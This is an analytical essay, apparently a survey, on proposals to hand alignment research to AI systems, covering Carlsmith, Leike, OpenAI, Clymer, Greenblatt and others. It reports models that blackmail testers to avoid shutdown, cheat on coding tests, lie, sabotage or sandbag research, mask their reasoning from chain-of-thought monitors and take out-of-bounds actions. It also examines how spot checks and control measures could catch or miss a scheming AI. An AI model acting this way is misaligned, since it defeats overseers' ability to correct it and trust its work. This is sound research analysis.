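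According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, if models are inclined to sabotage the research or hold back their best work, developers either lose the use of their best tools or trust them and fail to notice the damage. In 2025, Carlsmith thought that the models of the time were probably not scheming. If AIs capable of expert-level research arrive soon, he expects developers to build them in similar ways, so they may not scheme either. He adds that an AI can run an interpretability experiment without having any long-term goals of its own, and without such goals it has no reason to scheme.

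Developers then give the AI empirical work, as Chen and colleagues did with their ten alignment failures. In such work, experiments help show whether an idea is right. Carlsmith wants to begin with empirical work because he thinks people are fairly good at judging it, and because a great deal of it would help them judge the rest. For example, agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

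Next, people have to check what the agents produce. They can't read everything, since the point of automation is to do more research than people could. Suppose agents write 1,000 reports a week, 10 of them sabotaged, and people carefully check 50 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one sabotaged report is about 40% in the first week and about 87% over four weeks. Spot checks would therefore probably expose an agent that sabotages its work regularly, if the people reading a sabotaged report can recognise it. They would be much less useful against an agent that waits to sabotage the one report that matters, because that report has only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

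Developers use the research that survives to train and test a slightly more capable system, and they write a safety case before relying on it. If the case is convincing, they give the new system a larger share of the work. The first agents might only run experiments, while later ones choose the questions or judge arguments that no experiment can settle. If a round of research fails to raise the safety range, developers have to wait, which they may not want to do with a competitor close behind.

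### Carlsmith's argument for the indirect path

Carlsmith defends the plan with an argument that is supposed to hold however hard alignment turns out to be. It compares the humans-only path to an aligned superintelligence with a path on which people first build an alignment MVP, a safe, expert-level AI researcher. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence.
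2. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build an alignment MVP.
3. Humans with an alignment MVP could do any alignment research that they could have done without it.
4. So wherever the humans-only path would work, the path through an alignment MVP would work too.
5. Humans might be able to build an alignment MVP but not an aligned superintelligence, and the MVP might then help them do the rest.
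6. So the path through an alignment MVP works wherever the humans-only path does, and perhaps in other cases as well.

The first premise is almost trivial, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP. That case doesn't help, though, because the MVP is supposed to come before superintelligence. Carlsmith's more interesting claim is that some much weaker system would probably qualify too, and would be easier to align. He acknowledges that people can dispute this, since nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting trustworthy expert-level research out of an AI, and aligning the weaker system would then be hardly any easier. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring difficulties of its own.

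The fifth premise is strongest if the MVP is somewhat better than the top human experts. An MVP that is only faster would save time but would not give people new abilities. The time saved could still be decisive if people would otherwise run out of it.

Even if the whole argument is sound, it shows that a path is open, not that people with limited time should take it. Suppose that people who spent all their time on the research themselves would have a 30% chance of success. Alternatively, they could try for an alignment MVP first, with a 50% chance of getting one. If they get it, it has a 70% chance of finishing the job. If they don't, they have wasted most of their time and have only a 10% chance left. Their overall chance is then

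0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%,

which is better than 30%. But if the MVP had only a 40% chance of finishing the job, the total would fall to 25%, and they should have done the research themselves. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate the loss from a failed attempt, since learning to align an MVP is itself alignment research. Carlsmith thinks that the indirect path is also faster and likelier to succeed on the same budget, but this is a further judgement that the six steps don't establish. He points out that building a machine to do a job isn't always worth it, as anyone with one basket of laundry to fold can see.

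The calculation also assumes that people know whether they have built an alignment MVP, but they could have a convincing imitation. Carlsmith's definition requires the AI to be safe, so an AI that does brilliant work but sabotages a small part of it does not qualify, however well it does on tests. The AI must also be good at research that nobody can check by experiment. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build such an AI without first doing much of that research themselves, just as they might automate physics without doing much physics. However, he accepts that the case for trusting the AI would rest partly on judgements that no experiment settles. If people needed a lot of AI help with those judgements, it would have to come from systems that were not yet alignment MVPs.

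The argument also gives no reason against building neither system. Carlsmith accepts this, and lists never building superintelligence among the options if both paths are closed. He even says that if people had unlimited ability to hold back AI, they should probably go as far as they can with the labour they trust most, which would be human for some time. He prefers automation to a long halt because of a separate belief that a long halt would be very hard to achieve. MIRI thinks a halt is the more achievable of the two, and the six steps don't address that disagreement.

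Carlsmith also wonders whether anyone really intended to follow the humans-only path. He says the older picture was of a "seed AI" that people would align before it became superintelligent, and that would keep its aims as it improved itself. An AI that keeps its aims while improving itself is already doing alignment research. He suspects that many critics of automation object mainly to starting with an AI that people have not aligned well enough. If he is right, the two sides disagree more about how much humans must understand before AI does the research than about whether it ever should.

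### Leike's case in 2026

In January 2026 Leike argued, in *Alignment is not solved*, that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous the year before because of early results from companies' large expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Most of these models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries, and he now says the memo "didn't age well".

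He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. In these, one AI puts the tested model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and another AI judges the transcript. By this measure, the Claude models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as the best of them. The remedies were surprisingly simple. Anthropic added some training examples and prompts aimed at behaviour like the blackmail, and that behaviour fell to essentially zero in the tests.

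A model might behave well only because it notices that it is being tested. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice. The finished model noticed less often and also behaved better, which is encouraging because a model that behaved well only when it noticed a test should have behaved worse. Leike concludes that awareness of testing has some effect but explains little of the improvement.

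The second half of Leike's case is that people only need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They don't have to align superintelligence directly. Leike expects people to be able to follow what such a model is doing, because alignment research is their own field. He also thinks such a model is close. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers there said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

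The audits are good evidence that Anthropic can correct behaviour that people can read and recognise as bad. Leike says alignment is still on "easy mode" for this reason. He reports little progress on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where success has no clear criteria and human judgement is unreliable, even though his team worked on them for much of 2025. Automated alignment research is one of those tasks. He suggests several ways around this, including having developers concentrate on questions where they can measure progress, or let models try many ideas and replicate the interesting results. Even if all this fails, he says, people will get far more research done once their engineering is fully automated. That is probably true, but humans would still have to solve the hard part of the problem themselves, with better tools.

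A reader of the post objected that copies of one model, or closely related models, will tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If a model misreads an experiment because of a blind spot, it may make the same error each time it replicates the work. The reader added that developers can't check only the parts of the work that need judgement, since an agent uses judgement throughout, for instance when deciding which results to plot. This is the same problem as with the ten safeguards that share a weakness. Developers could reduce it by using models from different companies, although these often learn from similar data.

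Leike argues that a human-level AI could do the rest of the alignment research, because if humans can figure out how to align superintelligence, so can an AI as good as they are. This assumes that humans can figure it out. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that they can without a second chance, and an AI that does the research faster wouldn't give them one.

### OpenAI's plan after the summer of 2026

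In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described a plan much like its Superalignment team's original one. The company wants to build an automated AI researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision, and expects to have one by March 2028. By its own measurements, OpenAI already has a "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

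OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Leike worried about this overlap in 2022, but OpenAI now gives it as a reason to go ahead. Whether the overlap helps depends on what the company asks the system to work on.

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that there is no satisfactory theory of how the values a model learns in training generalise to new situations. He thinks that people are unlikely to develop one soon "without the help of more powerful AI", whereas some supporters of direct prevention want a theory of roughly this kind before anyone builds more powerful AI.

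In the meantime OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. This is a serious problem for the plan, because the models that would make the best researchers may also be the hardest for people to monitor this way.

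The summer's events also make Leike's audits less reassuring. Pachocki says that in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions clearly out of bounds. He thinks training on very hard goals can teach a model to bend good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal, and that another company's model probably did this in recent cybersecurity incidents. Audits can show that a model usually behaves well without showing how it will behave when a difficult task gives it a reason to misbehave.

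OpenAI paused some of its training in response to the incident, and it admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI systems that improve themselves (recursive self-improvement) while staying aligned. According to Fortune (2026), some people hope recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many AI safety experts fear it. Pachocki wants to automate the research, and he also wants companies and governments to coordinate to slow development when safety falls behind. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

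### Why humans can keep supervising

Humans still direct much of the work that AI agents do at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. These systems are well short of an alignment MVP, but getting closer to one would not by itself force people to stop supervising.

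Carlsmith points out that supervision need not slow the work much if people step in only when they find a problem. It also lowers the standard the AI has to meet, because developers might safely use a system they would not leave unsupervised. Clymer considers the more demanding case of an AI that people trust to replace human researchers entirely.

The value of this supervision depends on what people already know about the AI's motives. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an employer reviews an employee's code thoroughly enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee deliberately hides. That review is good enough if the employer has other reasons to think the employee is honest. Human review of AI research might be good enough under the same condition, so the plan starts by looking for scheming.

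People also have to find problems before it is too late to act on them, and they have to want to keep looking. Every check takes time, so a company in a race will be tempted to drop the checks that rarely find anything. Carlsmith also worries that talk of leaving the problem to AI will make people complacent about how much human work remains, or give companies cover for developing dangerous systems. He answers that people should say plainly whether the plan is good and deal with its misuse separately. That is fair, but a company can use the promise of automated alignment research to justify building the next system long before anyone has fulfilled it.

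### How the plan could fail

Carlsmith is hopeful about automated alignment research, but he lists many ways it could go wrong. One is that no amount of expert-level research would be enough, even from a perfect alignment MVP. Another is that some AI system takes over before any become good enough at the research. He thinks the second is unlikely, because an AI able to take over could probably also do top-level alignment research, and would eventually need to if it wanted its successors to share its aims.

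This partly answers the first half of Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma, since it suggests that AI capable of the research will exist. It doesn't address the second half, which is whether people could trust that AI. The plan needs a period when AI systems can do the work but are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Most of Carlsmith's attention goes to failures that could happen even if capable AI researchers exist:

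| Failure | What goes wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | People can't tell good research from bad, so the AI learns to flatter them or cheat, or they don't know what to make of its work | Starting with research that experiments can check, and using it to improve ways of judging the rest |
| Scheming | The AI sabotages its research, holds back its best work or tries to escape control | Preventing or detecting scheming or, as a risky temporary measure, accepting only work that people can check very thoroughly |
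| Scarce data | Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback | Finding other training material, though this could prove a deeper obstacle |
| Scarce engineering effort | Nobody does the tedious work of fitting AI systems to alignment research | Assigning people to do it |
| Scarce time and resources | The AI could do the research, but it gets too little computing power or staff attention, or more dangerous systems arrive first | Committing the resources and holding back more capable systems |

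Companies have commercial reasons to deal with part of this list. A model that cheats on coding tasks or flatters its users is also a worse product, and Carlsmith expects a lot of effort to go into such problems whether or not anyone cares about alignment. But while engineers can try again if flattery or cheating ruins a training run, they might not get that chance if the argument that a powerful system is safe turns out to be flawed. Companies might also solve the commercial problems too late, or only for work they can easily measure.

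Carlsmith calls the shortages extremely serious and says he has no fancy answer beyond people doing the work and making the time. The Superalignment team shows that this can easily fail to happen, even after a public promise. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but it gave no separate figure for alignment. Until companies publish such a figure and explain how they count it, outsiders can't tell how much of the new research capacity is going into alignment, which is supposed to justify building that capacity.

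## The case for handing the whole problem over to AI systems

In a February 2025 proposal, Clymer argues that human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves safely with AI agents and leave the alignment of superintelligence to those agents. He calls this "passing the buck." He thinks the worst risks will come from the most capable systems, but he expects AI to do most of the work of making superintelligence safe because the agents would work much faster than people and could study the systems they were trying to align.

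In Leike's plan, people can still follow the AI's research and reject what looks wrong. Clymer's plan gives up that check, and he points out that a developer could lose it without deciding to. Suppose AI agents do as much research in a day as 5,000 people, completing 10,000 tasks that would each take a person four hours. A researcher might still have to press a button to approve each deployment, but she wouldn't know if the agents were making up their safety results.

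### Replacing the human safety researcher

A developer could ask the AI to build a safe superintelligence, or only to build a more capable successor and hand the job over to it. The developer could also ask the AI whether people should trust it with either job. This would be circular if the developer just took the AI's word for it, but Clymer imagines AI agents doing years' worth of research on the question while people inspect samples of their logs. If someone asks whether the agents considered an objection, the agents show her where they did. After enough of this, people might conclude that more human research wouldn't change the answer.

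Clymer's standard for handing over is that the AI must be better than the people it replaces at everything the job requires, and at least as trustworthy. People leak secrets and make mistakes, and some might collude with a misaligned AI, so keeping them in charge isn't automatically safer. The standard is sensible for a developer that will build the next system either way, but it's less helpful to a government that could stop every developer, because an AI could be safer than the current staff and still be far too dangerous.

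Clymer expects the AI's ability to be fairly easy to test. For example, developers could remove recent safety research from its training data and see whether it rediscovers the results. It is harder to test whether the AI can be trusted. As in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Clymer thinks it would be odd for an AI's behaviour to change wildly when the real job begins, unless it had been faking good behaviour or an outsider had tampered with it. Behaving safely includes trying to stay safe, so the agents would also question one another and look for signs that their aims were drifting.

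In case that argument fails, Clymer suggests arranging the agents so that several would have to misbehave at nearly the same time to do any harm. He compares them to the Romanians who hated Nicolae Ceaușescu but lived under him for years because they couldn't coordinate against him. Unlike a dictator watching his generals, developers can record everything their agents write. But copies of one model can predict one another much better than generals can, and even Ceaușescu was eventually overthrown and executed. Clymer calls this kind of control brittle and wants it only as a second layer of defence.

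One reader raised a different worry, that an AI might lack skill at moral reasoning about new problems without having deceived anyone. If a government put a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy and she ruined it, people would conclude that she lacked a skill the job required, not that her kindness had been an act.

### What the AI systems would have to be like

Ryan Greenblatt addresses this problem in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Much of Redwood's work has been on controlling AI systems that might be scheming. For most of the post, Greenblatt assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, and asks what else people would need to defer to AIs safely.

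Handing over the whole problem would require AIs that are aligned even on work that nobody can check. They would have to try to find the right answer, rather than one that people like, when asked how the world should manage the risks from AI. They would also need good judgement where feedback is poor. For example, if they made a bad decision about when to build a more capable successor, the first clear sign might be a catastrophe.

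Eliminating scheming would remove more of the danger for some developers than for others. Greenblatt thinks that on the default path, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from AIs that scheme, at least if developers defer to AIs early. For a developer that tries hard and has months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming.

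Greenblatt's rough target is the judgement of top human experts. He says AIs with the judgement of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably all be good enough, although the four disagree enormously. Some people take such disagreements as evidence that good judgement about AI risk is very hard to achieve. Greenblatt replies that worse judgement within this range would mostly waste effort, perhaps making the work five times slower, and that human researchers would have the same trouble. He also expects the AIs to settle some disagreements by experiment.

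This seems to understate the danger of at least one disagreement. Soares thinks building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. If he is right, an AI that disagreed with him could not only waste effort but also build a successor that kills everyone, unless it changed its mind first.

The AIs would also have to keep their good qualities for a long time. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, which would amount to a decade or two of work for a large organisation. The AIs could ask people for advice, but few people would understand the project well enough to give it.

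Greenblatt thinks full deference to AI systems is probably the best option left if a developer is very short of time and can't get more, though he doesn't argue for that claim in the post. He says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. A hypothetical example shows why there might not be time for human supervision. Suppose a rival is three months from building something catastrophic, and the safety work needed to stay ahead would take human researchers 25 years. AI systems would have to do it 100 times faster. If people did even 5% of the work themselves at their usual speed, their share would take 15 months.

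On this reasoning, deference can be the right choice even when it will probably fail. Redwood Research's post says that a developer might expect the next company to do worse, and that if time is short enough, it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. The logic is fine, but it's dangerous in a race because every company can believe that its competitors would be more reckless, even though this can't be true for all of them.

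### Deferring to the weakest AI that can do the job

Greenblatt thinks developers should usually defer to AI systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed, rather than wait for smarter ones. He expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme and harder to catch. They are also harder to supervise during training and to control while people are still deciding whether to trust them.

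A smarter AI would work faster, but Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. He supposes that a smarter AI might work 500 times faster than people, and a weaker one 20 times faster. With either AI, people would first need at least a few months to learn how to defer to it safely. If those preparations take three months, and the work itself would take people 20 months, the weaker AI finishes after four months and the smarter one after just over three. The developer would take on extra danger to save less than a month. If a more capable AI is needed, the weaker one can spend what is, at its speed, a long time working out whether to build it.

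This advice depends on there being an AI that is good enough to defer to but not yet vastly superhuman. Greenblatt says such an AI might not exist, because good judgement in a field with little data may require learning from a few examples as efficiently as the best people do. An AI that learned so efficiently could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become very superhuman. He guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility makes deference look substantially less attractive.

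Companies may also get the order wrong. Greenblatt worries that they will put off handing over to AI while they continue training more powerful models, because handing over sounds scarier. They may also deny that they are deferring to AI at all, which would let them avoid asking whether their systems are trustworthy enough.

### The basin of good deference

The first AI would not need to be perfect if it could improve its successors. Greenblatt says that AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they build are even more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. This extends an older idea about corrigibility, that an AI that wants people to be able to correct it will help them make it more correctable. Greenblatt thinks that, besides wanting this, the AI must be good at managing a dangerous situation and must pass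 that skill on to its successors.

Clymer similarly imagines alignment as a ball in a bowl. Each new generation of AI faces slightly harder tasks than the last, which nudges the ball, and the agents notice what has gone wrong and let it roll back to the centre. A hard enough nudge would knock the ball out of the bowl. Clymer says he doesn't know whether alignment works like this, but argues that AI agents could investigate the question as well as people could.

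In a discussion with Clymer, Yudkowsky likened the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted the description after replacing "controlling" with "creating". The people at the bottom could not restrain those at the top, so the plan depends on each level making the next one trustworthy. Yudkowsky doubted that people could get even the first level right.

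Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but much less sure how hard it is to get into. If it doesn't exist, AIs could still do other work, but people could not rely on them to keep making deference safer.

Staying in the basin also takes effort, which Greenblatt calls a tax and measures against the research needed to make AI more capable. Suppose it would take four weeks of research to reach AI capable enough to end the danger from rivals. A tax of 25% would add one week, and a tax of 100% would add four. A tax of ten times the capabilities research would add 40 weeks, and a developer one month ahead of its rivals would have to skip some of this work or find more time.

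The AIs might gain that time themselves by sharing alignment methods with other companies, pressing governments for new policies, and coordinating with foreign rivals or sabotaging them. Greenblatt also expects the tax to fall eventually, because he thinks having abundant AI labour relative to computing power helps safety research more than capability research. But the tax could be highest at the start, when the AIs have had the least time to improve their methods.

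### What the estimate of over 90% assumes

Greenblatt's most optimistic estimate is a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" that AIs would manage the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. This assumes that the AIs start out aligned, capable and wise enough to do the job. It also assumes that they aren't scheming, since the post sets that possibility aside.

It is easy to mistake this for a 90% chance that handing over would work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first AIs aren't scheming, and a 70% chance that they are good enough in other ways if they aren't. If anything short of a good start is fatal, the overall chance of success is

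0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 38%.

The first two numbers are invented, but with them someone could accept Greenblatt's estimate and still expect deference to fail. He thinks people are unlikely to become justifiably very confident that deference would go well. Deference also requires the company to follow the AIs' advice, and Greenblatt worries that the company might tell them to go as fast as possible when they recommend slowing down.

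The estimate also depends on what happens to the risk as one generation hands over to the next. Imagine ten handovers in a row, each with a 95% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

Now suppose that each generation is better at the job than the one before, so that the chance of failure halves every time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on. Then the chance that all ten succeed is

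0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 90%.

The gap between constant and falling risk widens as the chain gets longer. At a constant 5% risk, fifty handovers would all succeed only about 8% of the time. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each handover, the chance that all succeed stays near 90% however many there are. Most of the danger is then in the first few handovers, so the starting risk matters a great deal. If the first handover has a 20% chance of failing, ten handovers would all succeed only about 65% of the time, even if the risk halves at every step.

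The risk could also rise with each handover, because each successor may be harder to understand than the last and further from anything people have tested. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and grows by a quarter at each step, the chance that all ten handovers succeed is only about 15%. But these calculations assume that every failure is permanent, while Clymer's analogy of a ball in a bowl allows for recovery. If later AIs repaired half of the faulty handovers in time, the chance of success over ten steps at a constant 5% risk would be about 78% instead of 60%.

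Supporters and critics of full deference are therefore arguing about which of these patterns is real. Researchers could test this by running a chain of handovers among weak models, in which each model helps to train the next. They would plant faults along the way and count how many each generation missed. A falling count would be some evidence for the basin if the faults got harder to find as the models improved. If the faults stayed equally easy, better models would miss fewer whether or not they could handle successors as capable as themselves.

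Greenblatt suggests two related tests. Developers could deliberately weaken the supervision a model gets in training, then measure how much worse it behaves on long tasks that are hard to check. If its behaviour hardly changed, they would have more reason to trust it on work they can't supervise. They could also give the AIs a trial project one-fifth as long as the real job. At 50 times human speed, even that could amount to several years of human work.

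No trial can include the most dangerous part of the job, building a more powerful AI, because doing that in a test would still create the AI. People would also struggle to grade the trial, because checking several years of conceptual research can take them months or years. As with Bob's time as mock dictator, good results would mean much more if people already had another reason to think the AI systems weren't pretending.

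### Questions of value and philosophy

Even under full deference to AI, people could still settle some questions themselves. Greenblatt wants them to decide how to govern the Earth in the long run and how to use the resources of space. The AIs would deal with the immediate dangers, keep humanity's options open and remain under the authority of some human group or institution. He considers this much safer than building an AI that pursues whatever it thinks is good.

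Reserving only the long-run questions for people is hard in practice, because the AIs would settle parts of them along the way. Greenblatt himself raises the case of an AI that lobbies a government to adopt a safety measure while a rival AI lobbies against it with superhuman powers of persuasion. It is unclear how persuasive the first AI should be allowed to be. He also asks whether an AI should commit a crime that would substantially reduce the risk of a takeover. Even an AI told never to manipulate people would have to decide what counts as manipulation when it understands them far better than they understand themselves.

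A reader of *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* hoped that people could do most of the high-level planning and defer to AIs mainly on carrying out the plans. Greenblatt thinks something like this could work at first, if strategy is the one thing the AIs are bad at. He doesn't expect it to last, because people may soon be too slow to plan for systems that do years of work in a month. He also doubts that people could lower their standards for the AIs much by keeping the biggest decisions for themselves, since they would still rely on the AIs' advice.

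In *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens thinks the philosophical work may come too late. By "post-alignment problems" he means the ways AI could still ruin the future after people have learned to align it, for instance by mistreating animals or AI systems that can suffer. He expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so by default AI research would set off an intelligence explosion before AI could answer the philosophical questions that should be settled first.

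One reason is that people don't know how to train for good philosophy. Experts can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but Dickens doubts they can tell whether Kant was better than Hume, and he thinks these problems need better work than either produced. Finding the right answer also isn't enough. By his account, nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. An AI that does what people want might work out that something is wrong and still do it for them.

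A commenter replied that a superintelligence with good enough values would probably solve the remaining problems itself. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" both for AI that does what people want and for AI that works out what is right and does it, and that almost nobody is working on the second. So the commenter's argument doesn't apply to a developer who plans to build the first kind.

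Greenblatt agrees that good conceptual work has to come before full deference, but he is more hopeful about getting it. He would train AIs in areas such as forecasting, where people can eventually score the answers, and hope that the skill carries over. He would then test whether they could reproduce or improve on unpublished research that is hard to check, such as some of MIRI's. Dickens thinks it looks infeasible to make AI better at philosophy relative to its other abilities. His argument is strongest for questions of pure value, where there are no forecasts to score, and weaker for the judgement needed to run a safety project. He favours a pause, though he doubts that people would use one to work on problems most of them don't care about, and he admits that an aligned superintelligence might do better.

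*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing over much more, including most high-stakes moral decisions. Forethought, a research organisation, published the essay as a personal guest post while the blogger was a visiting scholar there. The essay argues that AI could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to make decisions during an intelligence explosion.

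Much of the argument is that people could easily miss almost everything of value. On one view in population ethics, a future is better the more total welfare it contains, so a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be best. On another view, adding a life makes things better only if that life is good enough, so the same future might be worse than nothing. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people wouldn't act on the answer if they had it. If there are no moral facts, the AIs could instead act as a sort of parliament, giving each moral view seats in proportion to the support it would have among people who had thought carefully.

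Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose handing the problem to current AI, and says people should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should also have stable aims, show great philosophical ability (which professional philosophers could help judge), and have a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. The handover could be gradual, perhaps by giving AIs political rights and letting them eventually outnumber human voters. Humans could keep control of the region of space around them while AIs decided what to do with the rest.

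The essay compares this to representative democracy, in which people already hand over power to others. But voters can remove a bad representative, whereas people might never get power back from AIs that outnumbered and outthought them. The essay replies, fairly, that leaving humans in charge could also go terribly wrong, especially for any digital minds that humans chose to ignore. This is a stronger reason to take AI's moral advice seriously than to make the handover permanent, because people who keep control can still change their minds about how much to defer.

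The wider handoff also needs a different kind of AI. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs whose values change when they meet a good argument, even if those values end up far from what people believe now. Greenblatt wants AIs that stay under human authority through years of their own reflection. Clymer worries that a single piece of philosophy could spread through a population of identical agents and change what they all value. People might see AIs adopt a strange new moral view and be unable to tell whether it was a discovery or a mistake.

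## Slowing development to make time for the research

Greenblatt defends full deference mainly for developers who have almost no time left, and he would much rather they had more. Capability restraint aims to give them more time by slowing or stopping AI development while alignment work continues. MIRI wants everyone to halt until someone has solved the alignment problem. Others would slow down or pause once AI systems are good enough to help with the research but still too weak to take over.

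Carlsmith argues briefly for restraint, because safety work takes time even when AI systems do most of it, and a developer that builds the next system too early may never get to finish the work. Some opponents of restraint admit that there are realistic situations in which humanity survives only by slowing down. In those situations, he says, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants people to develop the ability to slow down now, so that they can use it if they get stronger evidence that they need to.

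### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's argument for urgency rests on two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the more capable systems then do that research faster and better. In the safety loop, people use trusted AI systems to make AI safer, for instance by aligning new models or testing them for dangerous abilities. This lets people safely use more capable systems, which do more safety work. According to Carlsmith, the scariest scenarios are those in which the capability loop accelerates while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor.

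The simplest model of the capability loop comes from Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*. Let R be the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and suppose that they improve it at a rate proportional to R. Then

dR/dt = kR,

and R grows exponentially. Lermen acknowledges that this leaves out slow experiments, limited chips and the possibility that good ideas get harder to find. But progress is fast even without the loop. The computing power available for AI has been doubling about every seven months, and better algorithms have been halving the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight. Together these trends double "effective" computing power about every 3.7 months.

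Lermen expects automation to help capability research more than alignment research, because capability gains are easier to score. An agent trying to make a model better at mathematics can check its answers, and a model can't fake being able to solve a problem. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is honest or would accept correction, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Alignment researchers also have to define some of these properties before they can measure them.

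Greenblatt, however, expects safety research to gain more once AI labour is abundant and computing power is scarce. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer could vary by type of alignment research.

Suppose that building the next generation of AI and working out how to align it would each take human researchers two years. If AI makes the capability work five times as fast but the alignment work only twice as fast, the new system could be ready in less than five months, while the alignment work would take twelve. Somebody would have to hold the system back for about seven months until the alignment work was done, and again for the generation after that if the speeds stayed the same.

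For this reason Carlsmith thinks it's misleading to imagine a single pause in which people solve alignment and then return to the race. He would rather have a standing rule that stops development at each new level until developers meet a safety standard, then lets them continue. He calls stopping development "red-lighting" and letting it continue "green-lighting", and he thinks people who want to shut everything down tend to neglect green-lighting.

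### What extra copies can't speed up

If AI did most of the work, the time needed would depend partly on how long experiments take. In three months, Clymer's 10,000 copies running at ten times human speed would do 25,000 researcher-years of thinking. That may still not be enough, because faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment such as a three-week training run.

If a fifth of a project consists of waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, then making the rest ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of

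1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6.

If a project would take people five years, including one year of waiting that AI can't shorten, AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed would complete it only about 4.8 times faster. Even faster or more numerous AI researchers couldn't reach a speedup of 5, so they couldn't finish the project in three months.

The copies could work on other projects while they waited, so much of the 25,000 years need not be wasted. But the most important question might require a series of experiments that each depend on the result of the last. Developers could shorten the wait with more chips if the experiments can run side by side, and better researchers might need fewer experiments. Neither helps much if the slow step is watching how a model behaves over months of real use.

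People are also slow to check the results. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Understanding the research before acting on it would therefore take people time that more AI labour can't replace.

### Whether companies would spend the labour on alignment

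The estimate of 25,000 researcher-years also depends on the copies working on alignment. A company that owns them could have them improve its products instead. Only a small share of the human researchers at AI companies work on alignment, and it's not obvious why a company would divide up its AI researchers differently. Its nearest competitor might be a few months behind, and the company could say every few months that it will turn to safety as soon as it can do so without falling behind.

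One answer is that companies will become more careful when their systems become more dangerous. They might, but a company that plans to could make its promise more believable by moving some of its staff now.

The share of researchers working on alignment may not have to change. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 50 of them work on alignment. If it adds 100,000 AI researchers and divides them the same way, 5,000 of them will work on alignment, more than the whole field has had for most of its history, but the other 95,000 will be making AI more capable. Keeping the same share is enough only if alignment research was already keeping pace with capabilities research and doesn't become the harder of the two as the systems improve.

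Companies have published little that shows how they divide their effort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. That could mean 10% or 40%, and it covers public communication as well as research. OpenAI once named a figure for its Superalignment team, but by Kahn's account the team never received close to that amount. The most informative figure would be the share of computing power that safety researchers receive in the months after a competitor releases a better model.

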